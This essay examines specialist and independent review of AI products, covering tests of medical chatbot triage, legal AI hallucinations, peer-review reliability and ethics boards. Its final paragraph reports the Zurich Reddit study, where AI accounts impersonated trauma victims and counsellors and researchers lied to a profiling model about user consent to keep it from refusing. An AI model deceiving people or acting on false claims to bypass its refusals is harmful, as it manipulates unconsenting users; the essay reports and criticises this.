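Two tests that developers commonly use would have missed these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios from real people. A company that tested its unreleased products only on simulated users could therefore be badly misled.

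Medical knowledge was not what the models lacked. They lacked a doctor's skill at interviewing, which exists because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

However, the models are old, as the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also paid £2.25 each to act out a scenario. Someone with a real headache can say whether it came on suddenly without checking a scenario, and has a stronger reason to care about the answer.

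### Doctors who advise and doctors who test

OpenAI consulted doctors extensively before it launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries worked with the company over two years. They gave feedback on its models' answers more than 600,000 times, an average of about 2,300 times each.

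Physicians also helped OpenAI build HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. The test rates each answer on qualities such as accuracy and communication, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 96.5% on the part of the test that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians. That model, or a close relative of it, appears to have been behind ChatGPT Health at its launch.

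Two days after the launch, a team at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began its own test. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 resulting vignettes to one of four levels of urgency:

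- **A:** stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- **B:** get an appointment in the next few weeks
- **C:** be examined in the next day or two
- **D:** leave for an emergency department immediately

For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether anyone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. Each of these four factors had two settings, which gave 16 conditions for each of the 60 vignettes and 960 responses in total.

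In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health chose C, a less urgent rating than the correct D. In one asthma case, it correctly explained that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. It also sent 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that these patients were told to seek immediate care, but ChatGPT Health sent none of them to an emergency department and recommended an appointment within weeks in most cases.

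OpenAI's physicians and the Mount Sinai team had different jobs. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how the company's physicians review example answers for accuracy, completeness, suitable caution and other qualities. They can improve a product before any patient uses it, on a scale that no outside team could afford. But nothing in OpenAI's descriptions suggests that they could delay the launch or publish a failure. The Mount Sinai team chose its own cases, decided on the correct answers before testing and could publish whatever it found. But it had no influence over the product and started only after the public had access.

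An AI product can have a high average score on HealthBench and still repeatedly fail on one kind of asthma attack. Advisers who grade thousands of answers improve the typical answer, while a tester can look for the specific case where the product fails. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard specialist in medical computing who did not take part in the study, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". A company that pays advisers would still need testers.

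### How much of the 52% came from the test

The 64 responses came from four vignettes about just two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Without the asthma cases, the error rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%. In a separate set of 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. The study is good evidence that the product mishandled these asthma cases, but weak evidence that it misses half of all emergencies.

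According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected to the format, arguing that the product is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for making a recommendation from a single message. The researchers had required a letter from A to D and forbidden clarifying questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that objection on six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models received the published vignettes, both in the original wording and rewritten as a patient might put them, and had to give either a letter or an ordinary answer. Two language models then converted the ordinary answers into letters. The table shows how often the six models gave the four emergency vignettes too low a level.

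| | Answer as a letter | Answer in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | 20.8% | 50.0% |

A more natural format made the measured rate worse, contrary to what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But every low rating for a prose answer to a patient's wording was a C, and the advice was usually better than a C implies. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. No letter on the scale fits that advice, and about 60% of all the prose answers similarly depended on something the patient hadn't yet reported. Neither study let the patient reply.

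Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew a general claim from an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The claim rested partly on an asthma case in which three models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to choose a letter, but 100% when they answered in prose. The effect reversed when they used the original vignettes. They could do this work because the Mount Sinai team had published its prompts and responses. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results cannot show that it performs well.

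The doctors also disagree about the asthma cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the missed emergencies as "presentations that no experienced clinician would delay". The physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro's team did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. Three physicians had agreed closely on the original levels, but they all belonged to the same research team and worked from the same guidelines. A company that consulted only one of these doctors would have heard a confident answer and might not have learned that others disputed it.

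The findings on suicide depend less on the format, because they record whether a banner with a crisis line's number appeared. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether such a patient needs a crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 suicide vignettes.

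The researchers also call the banner "inverted" because it appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a suicide method than for those who had. This is less certain, since the banner appeared for one of the six vignettes with a method and three of the eight without, a difference that could easily be chance. The inconsistency alone is a serious fault. An engineer could have found it by adding irrelevant text to the same message, but a psychiatrist would have known to start with messages about suicide.

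### Later models

Tests of later models mostly find lower rates of recommending too little urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The cases and scoring differ from Mount Sinai's, so the fall from 52% to 8% does not measure how much OpenAI improved its product.

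Users cannot rely on a chatbot's confidence to spot the remaining errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 responses that rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, and in 95.6% of all responses that included a confidence rating.

Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on what people would do otherwise. Bean's control group, which had no help from a chatbot, also underestimated how urgent the scenarios were. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no reports of serious harm attributable to the tools. However, several of those studies were small, so rare harms would be easy to miss.

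### Legal research tools

Legal scholars found serious faults in legal publishers' AI products, even though the publishers employ many lawyers. In a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to the publishers' databases, hallucinated more often.

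LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it is cited for, so a developer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed many of the errors. One tool relied on a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, which most American lawyers would have noticed at once. The cases that set out the test are real and easy to find, and a program that searches for relevant text may retrieve them without detecting that they are no longer good law.

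The publishers had the expertise to find these errors. The test cannot show whether their lawyers warned them, whether anyone asked the lawyers, or whether managers thought the error rate acceptable for a tool whose users are supposed to check the answers. The test dates from 2024, and the tools have changed since. Thomson Reuters also did not let the researchers use its main product until after they had published their first results.

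### Products that clinicians built

Clinicians can also build the product themselves. A Dartmouth College team that included psychologists and psychiatrists spent years developing Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on conversations written by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 were given Therabot for four weeks and 104 were put on a waiting list.

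Among people with depression, the average score on a symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. These are large effects, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which can make any treatment look better. The product's makers also ran the trial themselves. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or a reply was inappropriate, which would be expensive for a commercial app with millions of users.

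The trial shows that a chatbot built by clinicians can help people under supervision, but it had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't establish whether the clinicians' work made the difference. If a general-purpose model had reduced depression just as much, the years of expert writing would have added little to the treatment's effectiveness, although they might still have made it safer.

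Woebot offers some evidence on whether the market rewards this kind of care. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the company, and its staff wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, much as Tessa's designers did. About 1.5 million people had used the app when the company closed it on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medical devices.

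On that account, the company failed because it wanted to offer a treatment, which required evidence and official approval, and not because users disliked a cautious product. General-purpose chatbots that make no medical claims could talk to the same unhappy people without that evidence or approval. This fits the economic explanation, since the careful company paid for tests that its rivals avoided. But a founder's explanation may leave out other reasons. Users may have preferred chatbots that could discuss anything, and one closure is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

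### With and without specialists

No published study appears to have compared otherwise similar products built with and without specialists. The tests above find faults in finished products, some of which had a great deal of specialist help, but they cannot show how many more faults those products would have had without it.

A few results come close to a controlled test of outside expertise. Obermeyer and colleagues held the data and training method constant and changed only the label, which isolates the value of one well-informed decision. In a small extension of their own study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy on the 60 vignettes, compared with at most 86.7% in the other formats. But they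 ran this only once, and they tested a paragraph of instructions rather than the effect of having a clinician on the product team.

To measure a clinician's effect directly, researchers could give many teams the same model, budget and deadline, and randomly assign half of them a clinician with a say in what the product is for. Outside testers who didn't know which teams had a clinician would then look for serious faults. If they found such faults in 30% of the products built without a clinician and 15% of those built with one, the experiment would need about 120 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company has 240 teams building the same companion app, but researchers could use student teams, or AI agents with real clinicians advising half of them.

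## How well academic peer review works across disciplines

In academic peer review, outside experts can block a paper or grant proposal. The physicians who advised on ChatGPT Health apparently had no such power, so peer review is an obvious model for companies to copy. But reviewers of the same work often disagree, sometimes because they know different things and sometimes because their judgements are close to guesses.

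### From submission to decision

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, received 9,122 papers in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), at least three unpaid reviewers read nearly every paper without knowing who wrote it. Each wrote comments, scored the paper from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence. The authors had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then recommended a decision to the organisers, who accepted about a quarter of the papers. Journals work in much the same way, except that an editor decides and often asks for revisions first.

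The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sends each grant proposal to a panel of scientists. Usually three of them read it closely, write critiques and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). They discuss their differences, and the panel averages its members' scores. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that a council that includes members of the public then reviews the recommendation, and the director of one of the NIH's institutes makes the final decision. The paper also reports that some directors mostly follow the ranking, while others pass over better-scored proposals to suit their institute's priorities. So NIH reviewers are advisers too, though they have a fixed place in the process and the director sees their scores.

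### Panels that mix disciplines

Most members of an interdisciplinary panel cannot judge most of the proposals. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how such panels cope, using 81 interviews with members, chairs and staff of 12 American panels that awarded fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, describe several unwritten rules. Members defer to whoever knows the subject, judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's field, and do not attack other disciplines' methods. Breaking the rule of deference was the most common cause of conflict.

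One historian wanted to argue with a colleague about some proposals, but had to trust the colleague's expertise when told that there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian. Another was uneasy about how readily the panel accepted a lone historian's opinions without any check.

Everyone interviewed thought their panel had picked the most deserving proposals. This is weak evidence, because they were judging their own decisions and the organisers had chosen members who liked interdisciplinary work. Lamont also observed three panels for a later book, *How Professors Think* (2009). *Rate Your Professors*, a review of the book in n+1, notes that members sometimes traded votes and bullied one another despite the rules. Lamont's later comparison with panels in Finland found less deference where members' expertise overlapped, since specialists then had to persuade someone who could challenge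 them.

If a company set up a mixed panel with one clinician to review the companion app, that clinician would probably decide the panel's view on depressed users, because the lawyer and the engineers could not tell a standard clinical objection from an eccentric one. A second clinician might disagree with the first, as doctors did over the asthma cases in the Mount Sinai test.

### Two committees, the same papers

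The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, when the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
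|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and each would reject 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees rejected about 50%, so they did better than chance, but luck still played a large part in which papers were accepted.

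Some of the disagreement was trivial. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted two committees as agreeing if a paper was close to the acceptance threshold, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the friendlier committee, which may have increased the disagreement. But in 24 cases the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special prominence and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

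The problem does not seem limited to those two years. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. In its simulation for 2021, two committees with three reviewers per paper disagreed at almost the same rate as those in the NeurIPS experiment.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers only by counting their references. They therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with citations. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good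 ones.

Evidence from grants is similar. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the top 20% and found that the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, whatever the reviewers' expertise. Part of that gap arises because the "poor" range of the scale was much wider, so two reviewers could differ by more and still both reject an application.

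This is mildly encouraging for product review, because a company mainly needs to find the bad products and has less reason to rank the good ones. But a harmful feature may look fine until a million people have used it, while a weak paper's faults are usually visible in the text.

### What another reviewer adds

Journal reviewers agree poorly with one another. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts and the rest from differences between reviewers or from chance. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree.

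An editor can get a more reliable score by averaging several reviewers, because their random errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34, the reliability of the average rating is 0.68/1.34, or 0.51, for two reviewers and 1.36/2.02, or 0.67, for four. The second reviewer adds about 0.17, and the third and fourth together add about the same amount.

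Grant review would need more reviewers to be reliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-review reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. The lowest figures come from the NIH. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists re-reviewed 48 proposals. They estimated that three reviewers would give a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one. The last column below uses 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

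| | One reviewer | Two | Four | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Norwegian funder with the highest figure | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 8 |
| Norwegian funder with the lowest figure | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 14 |
| NIH proposals in the experiment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 35 |

NeurIPS reviewers seem to agree with one another about as much as journal reviewers do. In 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before any discussion. Applying the formula in reverse, with three reviewers on each committee, gives a correlation of about 0.31 between individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate for 2014 was higher. They estimated that about half of a typical score, after correction for harsh and lenient reviewers, reflected a quality that all reviewers could see. But with three such reviewers on each committee,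 the average scores should have had a correlation of 0.75, and the actual correlation was 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee had influenced one another.

Grant panels provide better evidence of that influence. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 proposals. They concluded that the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research it contained. Reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses did not give the same score. In their slides for the NIH, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) compared reviewers' agreement before and after they met, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between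 panels was −0.05, so each panel had reached a consensus that other panels did not share. Agreement among a product team's reviewers after a meeting is therefore little reassurance that other reviewers would agree.

The NIH figures probably understate how reliable review is in general. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every proposal that Pier's reviewers saw, some of them after revision. The same was true of the 48 proposals in Forscher and colleagues' analysis. The reviewers therefore had to tell good proposals from excellent ones, and the formula's *r* falls when proposals differ little, even if the reviewers are no worse. Reviewers for one of the Norwegian funders disagreed the least in absolute terms but had the lowest reliability, because nearly all its proposals had similar scores.

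Some studies find much higher agreement among reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among experts reviewing proposals for a European Union research scheme. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that Cohen's kappa understates agreement at journals. Using a different measure, it finds substantial agreement, but only on recommendations to accept. Studies usually find low agreement, but a funder or company would have to measure agreement among its own reviewers to know whether the same is true of them.

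### Disagreement worth having

The formula treats every difference between reviewers' scores as an error around one true score. That makes sense when three psychologists estimate the same risk, but not when a psychologist and a lawyer look for different problems.

Suppose one reviewer catches 30% of a product's problems and another catches 40%. If they miss problems independently, both miss 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so together they catch 58%. Now suppose they trained together, and the second reviewer spots three-quarters of what the first finds. The overlap is 22.5% of all problems, so together they catch only 47.5%. The similar reviewers would agree more often and look more reliable, but they would miss more problems.

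Beygelzimer and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement when they asked the chairs about papers that had split the committees. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. But some papers had split the committees because only one of them had noticed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. The organisers had planned for this. They accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected four papers on that ground. (Requests for a separate ethics review overlapped even less, with 23 papers from one committee, 22 from the other and only three in common.)

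Expertise may increase useful disagreement among reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists chosen for their knowledge of a proposal's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The specialists may have noticed problems on which informed people differ, or the funders may have sent them the hardest proposals. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

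A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless features and their errors are independent, together they flag 19%. With five such reviewers, a company that stopped for every flag would delay 41% of harmless features.

In the invented example of a thousand features, 50 were harmful, and a serious harm was ten times as bad as a delay. The reviewer who catches 40% of problems flags 20 of the harmful features and 95 of the harmless ones. Adding the reviewer who catches 30% finds 9 more harmful features but also flags about 86 more harmless ones. Preventing 9 harms makes up for 90 delays, slightly fewer than the 95 that the second reviewer adds. If harm were twelve times as bad as delay, the second reviewer would be worth adding. With the similar training described above, the second reviewer would find fewer than 4 more harmful features and would be much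 harder to justify, unless the two also shared most of their false alarms.

Averaging reviewers' scores avoids many of these delays, but it can hide a serious warning from one reviewer. For example, if five people score the risk of a long-term memory feature from 1 to 10, four might see nothing wrong and give it a 2, while the fifth, a clinician who has treated patients with delusions, gives it a 9. The average would be 3.4. A feature that mildly bothers all five and gets a 4 from each would rank higher, so the panel would look at that one first. Adding more engineers would make the average more reliable but give the clinician's score less weight. A panel can avoid this by averaging only scores from people who are judging the same thing, and by treating a serious objection from the relevant specialist as something to answer, as NeurIPS did with fatal flaws.

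A company inviting four reviewers could choose four clinicians, who would give a steadier estimate of the risk to depressed users. A clinician, a lawyer, a teacher and a security expert would cover more kinds of problem, but each judgement would depend on one noisy opinion. Inviting two people from each of the two fields that matter most may be a sensible compromise, since each specialist would then have a colleague able to object.

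Training reviewers seems to do little to reduce disagreement between them. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training, for grants and journals together, and no clear evidence of a method that works. They also expect little from training because reviewers' stable habits accounted for just 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and removing every difference in harshness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most disagreement arose from the particular pairing of reviewer and proposal. They expect more from clearer criteria and more time per review, and reviewers who had to assess a proposal in depth disagreed about 6% less.

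### Close experts and unfamiliar work

Some disagreement among reviewers comes from predictable biases and is not useful. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at an American medical school that randomly assigned 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each reviewer was to each proposal by comparing the standard subject terms for the proposal with those for the reviewer's own publications.

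Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those whose expertise was most distant. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the quality of the proposals cannot explain the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of what could go wrong. Lamont's interviews fit this explanation. Panel members said they were hardest on their own fields, and one chair had noticed that adding Middle East specialists reduced the number of Middle East proposals that got through.

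Highly novel proposals also received lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moderate novelty raised scores, and only the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. This finding is less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random, and the most novel proposals may have been less promising. If the lower scores do reflect bias, adding reviewers will not remove it, because averaging cancels only errors in opposite directions.

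Proposals that combine disciplines do worse too. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals to an Australian funding scheme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and say how much of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues turned these answers into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between very distant fields, borrowing a formula that biologists use to measure the diversity of species. A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. Their fitted equation was

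chance of funding = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.355 + 0.403 × *score*))

This gives 20.5% for a proposal within one field and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary proposals, a fall of more than a quarter. The pattern held in most fields. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so a penalty for large teams does not explain the fall.

Bromham and colleagues do not claim to know why interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bammer suspects, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, that reviewers from a single discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project will combine several. The proposals may also have been worse on average, since it takes time to learn to work with people from another field, and a project that spans two fields can lose focus. A funder could test these explanations by randomly sending some of the proposals to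 reviewers who have worked across the fields concerned and seeing whether the funding gap closes.

Boudreau found that experts tend to score work close to their own field more harshly, which makes a clinician's low score for a mental-health feature hard to interpret. The clinician may have seen a danger that the engineers missed, or may just be harsher about a familiar subject. A company could learn which by including a few features that have already proved harmless and checking how the clinician scores them.

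## Ethics review of research and the Stanford experiment

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether research is sound and worth publishing or funding. Institutional review boards (IRBs) assess the risks to participants and can stop a study, which is more power than most of the ethics workers in the company interviews had. But the boards' rules grew out of medical scandals and don't cover most AI work.

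### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of the effects of untreated syphilis. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study initially involved 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers did not ask for informed consent. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", and gave them free meals, medical examinations and burial insurance. Penicillin had become the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press had reported on it and an advisory panel had called it "ethically unjustified".

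Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, as Fikes notes in *Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment (1932-1972)*. The act set up a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. Its Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the greatest benefit. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

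The commission also had to say which activities needed review. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment to help one patient is practising medicine, however experimental the treatment. Research tests a hypothesis to add to general knowledge, and the commission wanted reviewers to examine any activity that involved any research. It added that doctors should study radically new procedures in formal research early on to find out whether they are safe.

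Product development fits neither category well. A company that adds long-term memory to a companion app isn't treating a patient. It does test a hypothesis when it runs an A/B test, but only to inform its own decision.

Federal agencies turned the commission's principles into regulations, and in 1991 they published a shared version, known as the Common Rule, in the Federal Register. The current wording, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and one must have no other connection with the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project cannot help review it.

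A board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and no university official can approve a study the board has not approved. The board can also suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. Researchers must get the board's agreement before changing an approved study, unless they are removing an immediate danger, but no similar rule governed changes to Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot.

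An ethics review board that lacks expertise in a subject may invite a specialist, but the specialist cannot vote. A clinical psychologist consulted about a chatbot would therefore have only what Abbott calls advisory jurisdiction.

### Why most AI work escapes

The Common Rule applies to research on human subjects, meaning living people about whom a researcher gathers information by interacting with them or by using private records that identify them. A team that trains a model on public text, or on medical records without names, may have no human subjects. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that boards such as Stanford's treat a study of an algorithm as outside their remit. A university team could therefore have used anonymous insurance claims to build a health algorithm like the one Obermeyer examined without any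 board asking whom it would disadvantage.

Even when a study has human subjects, the board looks at only part of the risk. Under the Common Rule, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If researchers test face-recognition software on volunteers, the board can ask who will see the volunteers' photographs, but not what a police state might do with the software. The Belmont commission had written that society must recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge, but the Common Rule does not give that job to IRBs.

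There is a case for the exclusion. Nobody can predict the distant effects of most research, and a board that could refuse a study because of its likely effect on public policy could also block findings its members disliked.

The Common Rule does not cover most private product work, because it applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money usually falls outside it. Some products, such as medical devices, face other rules. Even a federally funded product test would not always be covered, because the Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

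Academics who study people online don't always mention an ethics board either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an IRB or something similar. Some of the others may have had unreported approval, and many may not have needed it, since public posts are not private information.

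### Whether the boards prevent harm

Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm IRBs prevent. In *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) complained that countries were spending more on ethics committees without checking whether participants were any safer. They argued that audits and accreditation could improve a committee's procedures but left many of the most important questions unanswered.

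Fifteen years later the US government was in much the same position. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS oversees about 2,300 boards and inspects few of them. One HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. The two responsible agencies had not assessed whether the boards were effective, according to a passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*. GAO recommended that the agencies bring people together to work out how to measure effectiveness.

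*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 ethics review panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews. But in half the reviews, they did not discuss how the risks compared with the benefits, and in 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they did not discuss how to reduce that risk. The Common Rule requires boards to consider both. Some members may have settled these points while reading the proposal, but the pattern suggests that boards spend their time on what is easiest to check.

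It is also unclear whether a review board's job includes judging the science. *Flying Blind* reports that board members have said in interviews that they do not systematically judge a study's scientific merit, in some cases because they do not feel qualified. It considers this a failure, because a badly designed trial exposes patients to risk without producing useful knowledge. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* takes nearly the opposite view, and lists boards' frequent requests for changes to research design among the signs that they overstep their role.

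The boards could still be doing a great deal of good. A board that insisted on consent would have stopped the Tuskegee study, because the researchers depended on deceiving the men. But the boards' effect is hard to measure, because medical customs, lawsuits and newspapers have also changed since 1932, and every covered study must meet the same rules, which leaves no obvious comparison group. An inexpensive test would be to send several boards the same proposals with dangerous faults planted in them, and count how many each board finds.

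### Advice that researchers could ignore

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate AI model read users' old posts to guess their age, sex, race, location and politics, so the comments could appeal to them personally. The researchers' instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably to keep it from refusing.

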